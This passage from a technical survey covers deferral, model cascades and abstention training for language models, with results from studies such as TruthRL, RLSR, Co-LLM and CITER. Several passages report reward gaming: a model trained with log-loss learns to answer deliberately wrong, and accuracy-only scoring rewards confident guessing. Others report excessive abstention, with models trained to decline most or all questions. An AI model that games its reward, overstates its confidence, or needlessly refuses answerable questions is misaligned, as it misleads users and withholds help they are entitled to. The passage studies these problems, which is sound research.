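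In Liu and colleagues' main comparison, three Qwen models with 1.5, 32 and 72 billion parameters answered questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question. Joint training left these language models unchanged. It fitted only the deferral rule and small classifiers of about 200,000 weights each, which used embeddings of the question and a finished answer to pick one of the five options.

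An error counts as 1, and running the three models counts as 0, 0.05 and 0.06, respectively. The table compares two jointly trained cascades with FrugalGPT and TREACLE, which train only the rule for when to stop.

| Method | Error rate | Average cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, new loss | 16.3% | 0.034 | 0.197 |
| Joint training, cross-entropy | 18.7% | 0.033 | 0.220 |
| TREACLE | 19.5% | 0.033 | 0.228 |
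| FrugalGPT | 22.0% | 0.035 | 0.255 |

In a second comparison, Liu and colleagues included confidence thresholds tuned on validation data to minimise the same total loss. The jointly trained systems all had a lower loss than the separately trained ones. This is the most direct evidence so far that training for the whole system can beat a tuned threshold.

The new loss's lead is less solid than it looks, because the test set was probably small. The error rates in the table match 20, 23, 24 and 27 mistakes on 123 questions. If the test set was that size, the new loss beat TREACLE by four questions. Liu and colleagues report that its lead over the next-best method is statistically significant over ten trials. But under their stated protocol, such trials resample the same test set, which can't make up for having so few questions.

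A simpler system that always stopped at the middle model might also have had a lower total loss than any in the table. In another experiment on the same dataset, the classifier for that model, which has 32 billion parameters, was right on 91% of all questions, while the one for the 72-billion-parameter model was right on only 83%. If the 91% carried over, the simpler system's total loss would be about 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.14. The same figures cast doubt on part of the second comparison, because Mozannar and Sontag's method could choose only between the smallest and largest models there and so could not use the best one.

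Joint training also didn't always produce a good deferral rule. In a cascade of Llama models on grade-school maths, the smallest model's classifier was within 4 points as accurate on the questions it kept as on all questions, so the rule had hardly learned to pick out the easy ones. A router trained with the matching loss did better. At the lowest prices, it sent the smallest model 9% of the questions, and the classifier got 66% of those right, compared with 49% of all questions. This doesn't prove that routing is the better design, because it is easier to find easy questions for a 9% share than for the third or more that the cascade kept.

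One reason may be that deferral rules need more data than classifiers do. On artificial data, the classifiers' accuracy levelled off early in training while the router was still improving. Liu and colleagues therefore added a post-hoc repair for routers. It uses their strongest classifier to label a large set of unlabelled examples, and a smaller set with true labels to correct for that classifier's mistakes. The repaired router switches to a different classifier only if the data give high confidence that the change won't raise the loss. With 20,000 unlabelled examples, the repair corrected 10.65% of the routing decisions and made 1.45% worse, so even a jointly trained system can benefit from a post-hoc step.

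The theory behind the loss also assumes that the distribution of the answers' embeddings stays the same during training, so its guarantee wouldn't hold if the language models were fine-tuned too.

### Storing the large model's advice

A small model can also improve without any change to its weights. In *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the large model writes a short strategy whenever it answers a deferred query with enough confidence. The system stores the strategy with the query and its answer. When a new query arrives, the system finds the two most similar stored queries and adds their strategies to the small model's prompt. The small model then answers, and the system uses an ordinary threshold to decide whether to keep the answer. Wu and colleagues call this method in-context distillation.

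Suppose the clinic's large model has answered a question about ibuprofen and ramipril. Its stored strategy might be to check whether a painkiller raises blood pressure or makes the patient's tablets less effective. When someone asks about naproxen and losartan, the small model gets that strategy along with the question.

Wu and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo as the small model and Gemini-2.0-flash as the large one. Their baseline cascade used the same models and thresholds but no stored strategies. The table shows results for the two datasets on which the system answered every question. MetaMath, a maths dataset, contains many variations on the same problems, unlike the NASA history dataset. The last row is calculated from the other shares they report.

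| | MetaMath, threshold only | MetaMath, with strategies | NASA history, threshold only | NASA history, with strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade accuracy | 65.2% | 71.6% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Share sent to the large model | 49.3% | 23.7% | 26.7% | 22.5% |
| Small model's accuracy at full coverage | 35.0% | 58.2% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| Error rate among kept answers | 43.8% | 29.2% | 24.5% | 24.6% |

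On MetaMath, the main effect was that the small model got many more questions right. On the history questions, its accuracy hardly changed, but it kept about 4% more of the questions at the same error rate, so its confidence became slightly more useful. Total fees fell by 52% on MetaMath and 16% on the history questions, even though the longer prompts more than doubled the small model's token use.

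Wu and colleagues had calibrated the threshold on labelled examples, using a method meant to cap the error rate among kept answers. The targets were 40% for MetaMath and 20% for the history questions, and the baseline missed both. These misses are consistent with the method's guarantee, which Wu and colleagues set to hold with a probability of only 40% and 30%, respectively. A better threshold for the baseline would probably not have closed the gap. The system with strategies was more accurate while using the large model less, and changing the threshold alone can usually improve one of these only by worsening the other.

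Always using the large model would have been more accurate on both datasets, at 79.7% and 78.8%. The small model was weak by 2026 standards, and a current small model would probably have less to learn from stored advice on maths problems like these.

The small model's results depend heavily on which stored material it is given. When Wu and colleagues added only the similar questions and their answers, without the strategies, its accuracy on the history questions fell from 66.7% to 28.2%, and the cascade sent 65% of the questions to the large model. Randomly chosen strategies did little harm on the history questions but gave only a small part of the gain on MetaMath. The benefit therefore depends on general advice from a closely related question, which a clinic would have only if its patients keep asking similar things.

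The system adds strategies automatically and relies on the large model's confidence to keep out bad ones. If the large model is confidently wrong about one pair of drugs, the small model may repeat the mistake for every similar pair, with more confidence than before.

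## Can a language model be trained to abstain when it is likely to be wrong?

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers being correct, some answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. They argue that developers end up favouring models that guess because these scores guide their choice of training data, algorithms and finished models.

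OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it made almost three times as many mistakes.

The classic remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$, then an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p-L(1-p)$. This is above zero when $p>L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the penalty should therefore be

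$$L=\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is 3 for a confidence of 75%. This is Chow's rule in the form of a test score. With a penalty of 3, o4-mini averages −2.01 per question and GPT-5-thinking-mini −0.56, so a model that never answered would beat both.

Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when mistakes are not penalized and hold back when they are. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA this way. The models abstained more when the stated threshold was higher, but still answered too often. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

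They also tried having the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this lowered Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded even less to stated penalties. They gave 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions in maths, medicine and science, with penalties of up to 100 for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even though they got more than 10% of the questions wrong. If instructions have so little effect, the penalty probably has to be part of training.

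### Three rewards

In the reinforcement learning used here, the model writes several answers to each training question and a program gives each answer a reward. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards for their question more likely. The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence, so the model can state complete certainty every time without lowering its reward.

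Damani, Puri and colleagues added a penalty for misstated confidence in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Their method is called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $s$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R_{\text{RLCR}}=z-(s-z)^2 .$$

The squared term is the Brier penalty. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating a confidence of 1 gives an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while stating 0.6 gives 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, the highest possible. In general, the best confidence to state is the true probability $p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. The model therefore earns more reward both by stating its confidence accurately and by being right more often.

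Log-loss, another common penalty, also favours stating the true probability, but it can give a deliberately wrong answer a higher reward than one that is probably right. With log-loss, the best expected reward for the 60% answer is 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets 0. On a toy task in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a model trained with log-loss learned to answer this way on nearly every question, so its calibration was almost perfect but its accuracy was zero. The model trained with the Brier penalty got 34.4% right with a calibration error of 0.02. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier penalty avoids this problem because it never exceeds 1, so it can never outweigh the point for a right answer.

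Thresholding depends on the order of the confidence scores, and neither reward targets that order directly. Luo and colleagues designed a third reward that does. Their method, reinforcement learning for selection reward (RLSR), is based on the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC).

### Turning AURC into a reward for each answer

AURC gives confident errors more weight, because a wrong answer in place $k$ of the ranking raises every selective risk from there down to the last place, $N$. RLSR uses this weight as the size of the reward:

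$$w_k=\sum_{j=k}^{N}\frac1j,\qquad R_{\text{RLSR}}=\begin{cases}+w_k&\text{if the answer is right}\\-w_k&\text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

AURC counts only errors. A reward that did the same would give every right answer 0, so a confident right answer would earn no more than a lucky guess. Rewarding right answers as well doesn't change which ranking is best, because the weights always add up to $N$ and the rewards therefore add up to $N(1-2\,\text{AURC})$, which is highest when AURC is lowest.

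An answer's rank depends on all the other answers, and ranking the whole training set at every step would take far too long, so Luo and colleagues rank only the answers in the current batch together. Each batch has 1,536 answers, 32 written by the model for each of 48 questions. The top rank then has a weight of about 7.9, more than ten times the weight of the middle rank.

The table works through a tiny batch of two questions with three answers each.

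| Question | Answer | Stated confidence | Weight | Reward | Reward minus the question's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.95 | 2.45 | +2.45 | +1.74 |
| B | wrong | 0.90 | 1.45 | −1.45 | −0.90 |
| A | wrong | 0.80 | 0.95 | −0.95 | −1.66 |
| A | right | 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.62 | −0.09 |
| B | wrong | 0.50 | 0.37 | −0.37 | +0.18 |
| B | right | 0.30 | 0.17 | +0.17 | +0.72 |

Training makes an answer more likely if its value in the last column is positive. On question A, only the confident right answer becomes more likely, and the hesitant right one becomes slightly less likely. On question B, the hesitant wrong answer becomes more likely because it is less bad than the confident wrong one. Like AURC, RLSR depends only on the order of the confidences, so it does nothing to improve calibration.

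The per-answer reward also has a weakness that AURC lacks. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $w_k(2p-1)$. If $p$ is above one half, this is highest when the answer is ranked first, so the model is rewarded for giving full confidence to a 60% answer as well as to a 95% one. AURC would be lower with the 95% answer ranked higher, but the reward for the 60% answer doesn't include the increase in AURC from ranking it above the 95% one.

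### RLSR's results

Luo and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B with each reward on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts from incomplete or distracting evidence. The table gives the results on HotPotQA test questions.

| Reward | AURC | Calibration error | Accuracy, most confident 10% | Accuracy, most confident 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 37.8% |
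| Correctness only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 50.4% |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 57.2% |

RLSR has the lowest AURC, though RLCR is far better calibrated. The three trained models had similar accuracy over all questions, so the difference in AURC comes mainly from how they ranked their answers. To check this, Luo and colleagues compared the models' stated confidence on questions that all three got right or all three got wrong. The model trained for correctness averaged 1.00 when right and 0.98 when wrong, and RLSR averaged 0.89 and 0.52. RLCR's confidence was about right on average but hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, with averages of 0.45 and 0.39.

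RLSR's advantage was smaller on other datasets. When Luo and colleagues trained and tested on maths, AURC was 0.24 for RLSR and 0.26 for RLCR. On six datasets unlike HotPotQA, the HotPotQA-trained RLSR model had an AURC of 0.41, compared with 0.44 for the untrained model. But with 32 questions per batch instead of 48, its AURC on those datasets rose to 0.47, worse than the untrained model's. RLSR's benefit on unfamiliar questions may therefore depend on a large batch.

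Luo and colleagues also tested the three HotPotQA-trained models on MedQA, which consists of medical exam questions. All three answered 57% to 59% correctly. They then used separate questions to set the threshold for keeping an answer, aiming for 75% accuracy among the kept answers. RLSR reached 78.9% accuracy but answered only 3.0% of the questions. RLCR reached 72.2% and answered 1.4%. No threshold brought the correctness-only model up to the target.

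These percentages come from very few answers. RLSR kept about 38 of the 1,273 test questions and got about 30 right, so its true accuracy could plausibly be between 64% and 89%. RLCR kept about 18, and one more right answer would have put it above the target. A clinic would also gain nothing from such low coverage, because if the small model costs 1 per query and the large one costs 20, deferring 97% of queries costs more than sending every query to the large model.

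RLSR also requires a program that can check each answer, so Luo and colleagues leave open-ended text and conversations outside its scope.

### A separate score for "I don't know"

A model can also learn to write "I don't know", which removes the need for a threshold. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a right answer with +1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1, so answering is worthwhile when the model's confidence is above 50%.

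They also explain why training for correctness alone removes abstention. Suppose the model writes several replies to a hard question, and all of them are either wrong or "I don't know". A reward that counts both as failures gives them the same score, so training does not favor the abstentions. If one reply is right, the abstentions score below average, and training makes them rarer. When Wei and colleagues trained with such a reward, the abstention rate quickly fell to nearly zero.

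The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents, averaged over four sets of factual questions.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Correctness-only reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

TruthRL lowers accuracy by 7.8 points and the error rate by 28.9 points. This is a good trade if a wrong answer does more than 27% as much harm as a right answer does good, a low threshold for a clinic.

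Excessive abstention is a bigger problem with R-Tuning, an older method that Wei and colleagues used as a baseline. They had the model answer each training question 256 times. If it was never right, they replaced the correct answer with "I don't know", then trained the model to imitate the revised answers. Without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-7B then abstained on 79% of questions and got 9.8% right, compared with 22.7% before training. Many of R-Tuning's abstentions were unnecessary, since TruthRL got 18.6% right with only slightly more errors.

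Mohamadi and colleagues vary the penalty in a method they call reinforced hesitation. A wrong answer scores $-\lambda$ instead of −1, and they train a separate model for each value of $\lambda$. On hard maths problems, Qwen3.5-4B got about 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong with no penalty. With $\lambda=1$ it got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong, so it withheld one right answer for about every five errors it avoided. With $\lambda=10$ it got about 63% right and 2.75% wrong, withholding seven more right answers for each further error it avoided. That exchange is worthwhile if errors warrant a penalty of 10, but a clinic that set $\lambda$ to 10 merely to be safe would decline many questions that the model could have answered.

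Too high a penalty can stop a model from answering at all. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with $\lambda=20$ learned to abstain on everything. With $\lambda=10$, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles partway through training, but on only about 10% of them by the end.

Abstention can also trigger deferral. Mohamadi and colleagues built a cascade from the models trained with different penalties, starting with the most cautious and moving to a less cautious one after each abstention. On the maths problems, the cascade reached 90.0% accuracy using an average of 1.58 models per problem, while the model trained without a penalty reached 88.6% alone. The gain is small partly because all the models are the same size, so deferral never passes a problem to a stronger model.

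### Abstention without training for it

Changing a trained model's caution is difficult. Mohamadi and colleagues tried training a single model with a range of penalties, each stated in the prompt, but it responded only weakly to them and did not match the models trained separately for each penalty. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a model only for accuracy, then having it abstain when a confidence score falls below a threshold. This method, called TAPS ("train for accuracy, then post-hoc select"), lets a clinic change the share of questions the model answers by moving the threshold.

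Their argument rests on where the gains from abstention training come from. Suppose a model has an error rate of $r_0$ before training, and afterwards answers a share $c$ of the questions. Let $D$ be the share of the withheld questions that it originally got wrong, and $A$ the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it spoiled, as a share of the questions answered. The new selective risk is

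$$r=\frac{r_0-(1-c)D}{c}-A .$$

If a model originally got 40 of 100 questions wrong and training makes it abstain on 30, including 24 of those 40, then 16 errors remain among its 70 answers. If training also leads to a net five fewer errors among those answers, 11 remain, and the selective risk is 11/70, or 15.7%.

Zhang and colleagues measured both terms for TruthRL on three models and three sets of factual questions. On average, the original model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that the TruthRL model declined to answer. The figure was 84.6% for a threshold on the original model's semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of repeated answers vary, and 59.5% for a threshold on token probabilities. On these tests, training the model to abstain was therefore no better than using semantic entropy to choose which questions to decline. TruthRL's remaining advantage came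 from correcting answers, with $A$ averaging 5.07%.

TAPS also improves the model's answers by training for correctness. Zhang and colleagues compared it with TruthRL at equal coverage, using a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal representations) for the confidence score. TAPS had a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its error rate was 1.5 points lower on average across all 27. All of this lead came from the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, where TAPS had a lower error rate in all nine comparisons, by 5.05 points on average. On the other two models, its error rate was lower in 8 of 18 comparisons and 0.3 points higher on average. TAPS therefore only matches TruthRL on those models, but it also lets the operator choose the coverage.

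TruthRL offered very little control over coverage, even with retraining. Zhang and colleagues trained versions with a reward of −0.5, 0 or +0.5 for abstaining. The models should then answer only when their confidence is above 25%, 50% or 75% respectively, so coverage should drop sharply from the first version to the last. For Qwen3-8B on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, coverage was 20.3%, 20.1% and 19.0%. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points. Reinforced hesitation did change how often models abstained, so the lack of control may depend on the task or the training setup.

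### Why entropy is not enough

TAPS needs a reliable confidence score, but training for correctness can make that score less reliable. This training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every setting Zhang and colleagues tested. But for Llama 3.1 8B, it often made token probabilities and semantic entropy much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe degraded less because they refitted it after training. At TruthRL's default coverage, the average error rate was 27.4% with semantic entropy and 26.0% with the probe.

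Entropy also misses mistakes that a model makes consistently. Phillips and colleagues found many wrong answers with a semantic entropy of zero. A probe can sometimes catch such mistakes because it uses labeled examples to learn where the model tends to fail.

The probe is sometimes the weaker signal, however. On general-knowledge questions, Phillips and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.884 for semantic entropy and 0.813 for the probe with Llama 3.2 3B, but with Qwen3 4B the probe did better, at 0.888 against 0.844. The two scores were only moderately correlated, which is why combining them usually worked best. Zhang and colleagues also found that entropy did better than the probe on two of the three datasets for Qwen2.5-7B.

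A clinic would therefore have to compare the scores on its own model and questions, and repeat the comparison after each round of training. Each comparison needs answers marked right or wrong. A program can mark answers to exam questions, but the clinic would probably have to pay clinicians to mark advice to patients.

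## How can a model hand over only part of its work?

A threshold on the whole answer defers all of it or none of it, even when the small model gets most of the text right. Suppose the clinic's assistant writes a 200-token letter about ibuprofen, and only the ten tokens that name the drugs and the dose are hard. If the small model uses 1 unit of compute per letter and the large one uses 20, a cascade that rejects the small model's draft uses 21. If the large model wrote only the ten hard tokens, its writing would use 1 unit, and the whole letter would use 2.

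That figure leaves out the cost of reading. Before a language model can write a token, it has to process all the text before it, including text another model wrote. It can process many tokens at once, so reading is cheaper than writing, say a fifth of the price per token. Reading the letter once then adds up to 4, for a total of 6, but only if the large model keeps its intermediate results in memory between calls. If it starts afresh each time, ten calls spread evenly through the letter read about 1,000 tokens and cost 20, which brings the total to 22 and removes the saving. A small share of tokens handed over is therefore weak evidence that a system is cheap or fast.

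### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding, a technique from 2023, also uses two models to write one text, but it isn't deferral. The small model drafts a few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The system keeps the draft up to the first token that fails the check and replaces that token, and then the small model drafts again.

Checking is fast because writing one token at a time leaves most of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate in *CITER* that a large model does about one arithmetic operation for every byte it moves from memory, on a chip that could do more than 600. The chip spends most of its time moving the model's weights, so checking five tokens takes hardly longer than writing one.

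The check is designed to reproduce the large model's probabilities. Suppose the small model gives "Avoid" a probability of 0.7 and "Take" 0.3, while the large model gives each 0.5. The system accepts a drafted "Avoid" with probability 0.5/0.7 and otherwise replaces it with "Take". It always accepts a drafted "Take". The system therefore outputs "Avoid" with probability 0.7 × 0.5/0.7 = 0.5, the same as the large model would alone.

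Speculative decoding therefore changes speed but not quality. It can also waste good drafts, since it may reject "Don't take" because the large model would have written "Avoid". Zheng and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model drafting for a 72-billion one, and on two maths datasets the large model accepted so few drafts that the method moved more data than using the large model alone. A deferring system gives up the guarantee of identical output and leaves most of the small model's tokens unchecked, so its text can be better or worse than the large model's.

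### Co-LLM's hidden choice

*Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models* (Shen, Lang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Co-LLM, a system in which a small model either writes the next token or calls an assistant, usually a larger or more specialised model. The choice depends on a gate, a small component added to the first model that turns that model's internal state into a probability $g_t$ of calling the assistant for token $t$.

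The training texts carry no labels for which model should write which token. Shen and colleagues treat the choice as hidden and add up both possibilities. If $P_S$ and $P_L$ are the probabilities that the small model and the assistant give to the correct token $x_t$, the system's probability is

$$P(x_t)=(1-g_t)\,P_S(x_t)+g_t\,P_L(x_t)$$

and training minimises the sum of $-\log P(x_t)$ over the text.

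Suppose the correct token is "ibuprofen", and the small model gives it a probability of 0.2 while the assistant gives it 0.8. With the gate at 0.3, the mixture probability is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. Raising the gate to 0.6 increases the mixture probability to 0.56 and reduces the loss from 0.97 to 0.58, so training opens the gate. If the assistant gave the token a probability of only 0.1, opening the gate would lower the mixture probability, so training would close the gate.

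The same loss also trains the small model. At a gate of 0.3, the small model contributes 0.14 of the combined probability of 0.38 for "ibuprofen", so the loss pushes it to raise its own probability for that token only 37% (0.14/0.38) as strongly as ordinary fine-tuning would. At a gate of 0.6, this falls to 14%. The small model gradually leaves such tokens to the assistant, whereas cascade-aware training keeps training the small model on tokens that only the large model gets right.

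The loss doesn't penalize calls to the assistant, so the gate also learns, though more slowly, to open where the assistant is only slightly better. A threshold on the gate, applied after training, limits these calls. Shen and colleagues chose the threshold separately for each task, using 20 to 60 validation examples.

The Co-LLM experiments used Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. The assistant was the original 70B model, without fine-tuning on the task.

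| Test | Fine-tuned 7B alone | Co-LLM | Fine-tuned 70B alone | Tokens from the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 69.3 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 10% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 34.5 | 45.0 | 52.5 | 10% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 7.6 | 15.1 | 11.7 | 60% |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 33.0 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 20% |

The two models together did much better than the assistant alone, the original 70B model, which scored only 13.5 on GSM8K and 2.1 on MATH. Shen and colleagues show how this can happen with the question of what $a^3 \cdot a^2$ is when $a=5$. The small model alone answered 125, and the assistant alone, here an untuned maths model, produced no useful solution. When the assistant wrote 40% of the tokens, the small model kept the solution in the expected form and the assistant did the calculation, giving the correct answer, 3125.

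Some of the gain on GSM8K may be due to chance, because the test had only 200 questions. In one comparison, Shen and colleagues used fixed labels to train the gate to open wherever only the assistant's top token was correct. That system scored 40.0, but its threshold was so high that it never called the assistant. The small model therefore scored 40.0 on its own, 5.5 points above the ordinary fine-tuned model. The gain on MATH is more convincing because it was measured on 750 questions, though the assistant wrote most of the text there.

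Proxy tuning, which combines the scores of one large and two small models at every token, scored higher than Co-LLM on all four tests, but it needs the large model for the whole text. Shen and colleagues compare the methods by the number of calls to each model and give no running times. They argue that the context is easy to read in parallel, which is true if the large model keeps its earlier results in memory.

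Handing over single tokens is also risky because Co-LLM can't go back and correct them. In one example, the assistant model's contribution to a recipe led to an endless list of chopped herbs. A wrong word in a letter to a patient could likewise cause errors in the sentences that follow.

### Judging a token by the final answer

Co-LLM's gate learns only from how well each model predicts the next token. Zheng and colleagues argue that a router should also take account of what happens afterwards. Their system, CITER, adds a small network that chooses between two language models at each token, and it trains the network on labels from three cases:

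- If the small model's token matches the reference text, the label is "small".
- If only the large model's token matches, the label is "large".
- If neither matches, the system writes the small model's token, finishes the answer with the current router, and checks the result. The label is "small" if the final answer is right and "large" if it is wrong.

Suppose the reference letter begins with "Avoid ibuprofen", while the small model would begin with "Please" and the large one with "Do". Neither token matches the reference, but "Please" may still lead to a good letter, in which case there is no reason to use the large model for that token.

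Finishing an answer for every token would be slow, but one of the two models predicts about 80% to 90% of tokens correctly, so only the remaining tokens need it. The router helps finish those answers, so its training labels depend on the router itself. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained it in two rounds, and a third brought no further improvement.

The look-ahead accounts for much of CITER's performance. Zheng and colleagues compared full CITER with a version that always chose the small model in the third case. Full CITER reached the same accuracy with up to 42% less computation, or up to 23% higher accuracy with the same computation. But if the look-ahead ends in a wrong answer, CITER marks the large model as the better choice without checking whether its token would have led to a right one. On a question that neither model can answer, such as the rash described in five words, the router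 therefore learns to call the large model even though it doesn't help.

The main experiments used Qwen2 models of 1.5 and 72 billion parameters on three multiple-choice datasets and two mathematical ones. Both token-level methods beat RouteLLM, a whole-query router, on every dataset. Compared with Co-LLM, CITER cut computation by up to 27% at equal accuracy or raised accuracy by up to 17% with equal computation, according to the results section, though the paper's introduction gives 30% and 25%. These are the best cases across many thresholds, and one dataset had only 69 test questions.

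"Cost" here means a calculated amount of data moved from memory, not measured time. The calculation counts each token toward the model that wrote it and counts nothing for switching, on the grounds that both models sit on the same device. CITER keeps each model's earlier results in memory, but when the large model takes over after the small one has written 30 tokens, it still has to process those tokens, and the calculation leaves this out. A clinic that runs the small model on its own computer and the large one at a provider would also wait for the network at each switch.

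### A token-level loss with a guarantee

Neither Co-LLM nor CITER proves that its training finds the best deferral rule. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* does, for a small model that stays fixed. At token $j$, let $\ell_j$ be the loss from keeping the small model's token and $c_j$ the cost of the expert's, which can include the expert's mistakes. The rule computes a score $r_j$ from the query and the text so far, and defers when the score is zero or more:

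$$L_j=\ell_j\,\mathbb{1}_{r_j<0}+c_j\,\mathbb{1}_{r_j\ge 0}$$

This loss jumps at zero, so the paper replaces it with the smooth surrogate

$$\ell_j\log(1+e^{-r_j})+c_j\log(1+e^{r_j}).$$

The first term raises the score when the small model's token is bad, and the second lowers it when the expert is expensive or wrong. Setting the slope of the expected surrogate to zero gives a best score of $\ln(\bar\ell_j/\bar c_j)$, where the bars mark expected values. This score is positive exactly when the optimal rule would defer. If the small model's token has a 50% chance of being wrong and the expert's expected cost is 0.2, the best score is $\ln 2.5$, or about 0.92, so the system defers.

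The size of the vocabulary doesn't appear anywhere, because the rule only determines whether to keep or defer each token and leaves the small model's token scores unchanged. This avoids the problem that a surrogate with one score per label has with 50,000 labels. However, the guarantee doesn't cover methods that also train the small model, such as Co-LLM. The rule is also based on each token's immediate loss, so even a perfect rule of this kind can keep a token that looks harmless but leads to errors later in the text.

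In the text experiment, a small T5 language model summarised news articles in at most 20 tokens, with a larger T5 as the expert. A token counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the reference summary. The table shows how much each rule improved on random deferral, averaged over all proportions of tokens handed over.

| Deferral rule | Improvement on random |
|---|---|
| Trained rule, token by token | 7.6% |
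| Threshold on token probability | 5.5% |
| Threshold on token entropy | 5.1% |
| Best rule for whole summaries | 0.4% |
| Ideal rule | 15.5% |

Most of the improvement came from deferring single tokens instead of whole summaries, and a plain threshold was enough to get it. Training the rule added about two points, and each method had a standard deviation of roughly one point over five runs of 100 articles. The guarantee doesn't strictly apply here either, because it requires every deferral to have some cost, and this experiment assigned no cost when the expert's token was right. The paper measures cost by the number of tokens deferred and doesn't report timings.

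Some experts, such as a clinician completing a letter, can't practically supply one token at a time. For them, the paper describes a rule trained to pick one point in the sequence, after which the expert writes everything. On routes through 50 cities, with a conventional optimiser as the expert, this rule improved on random deferral by 11.5%, compared with 6.2% for the best whole-route rule. On summaries it gained only 2.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. The rule did worse on summaries when it could choose any position than when it chose from a coarser set, probably because neighbouring handover points differ too little for it to learn to tell them apart.

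### When the large model's token doesn't help

Two models often write different tokens with no difference in meaning, as when one writes "so" and the other "therefore". According to *FutureBridge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier system, R2R (2025), identifies the differences that matter by having the large model continue the text from each model's preferred token. A verifier then decides whether the small model's token has changed the course of the reasoning.

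A small model seems to need a large model's help with only a few tokens. *Select to Think* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. When the large model wrote only the 1% or so of tokens where the two models' probabilities differed most, accuracy on the MATH-500 problems rose from 54.4% to 80.0%, compared with 78.3% for R2R.

Ye and colleagues then asked whether the large model needs to write any tokens itself. At the same tokens, the small model's top choice matched the large model's choice only 30% of the time, but its top eight candidates included that choice 95% of the time. In Select to Think, the small model proposes eight tokens, and the large model only ranks them by its own probabilities. This worked about as well as letting the large model write the token.

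A local version works without the large model. Ye and colleagues trained the small model to predict which candidate the large model would rank first, storing the score in vocabulary entries that the small model never uses for text. On MATH-500, the small model predicted correctly 69% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random pick.

| System | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|
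| Small model alone | 54.4% | 9.3 |
| Local selector | 67.5% | 10.2 |
| Large model ranks candidates | 81.1% | 40.5 |
| Large model writes the tokens | 80.0% | 40.5 |
| Large model alone | – | 31.9 |

Although the large model helped at only 1% of tokens, both systems that used it were slower than the large model alone. Each took almost exactly 41.2 seconds, the sum of the two models' separate times, as expected if both models ran at every token. They must do so if the system compares their probabilities to decide when to intervene. The local selector captured about half of the improvement and added only a second, but it doesn't defer to the large model, since the small model does all the work.

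Li and colleagues question the large model's ranking of tokens. The large model may give the highest probability to a token that begins a shortcut, while the small model needs an intermediate step to get the rest right. The better token is the one the small model can continue from. In a dosing calculation, for example, the large model might jump straight to the daily total, leaving the small model to continue from a figure it can't reproduce.

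To train for this, Li and colleagues stop the small model where it is uncertain and have the large model finish the solution. They keep the solution only if its final answer is right. They then remove its first token, put each candidate $c$ in that place, and measure how probable the small model finds the same continuation $f$:

$$B(c)=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log p_S(f_h\mid s,c,f_{<h})$$

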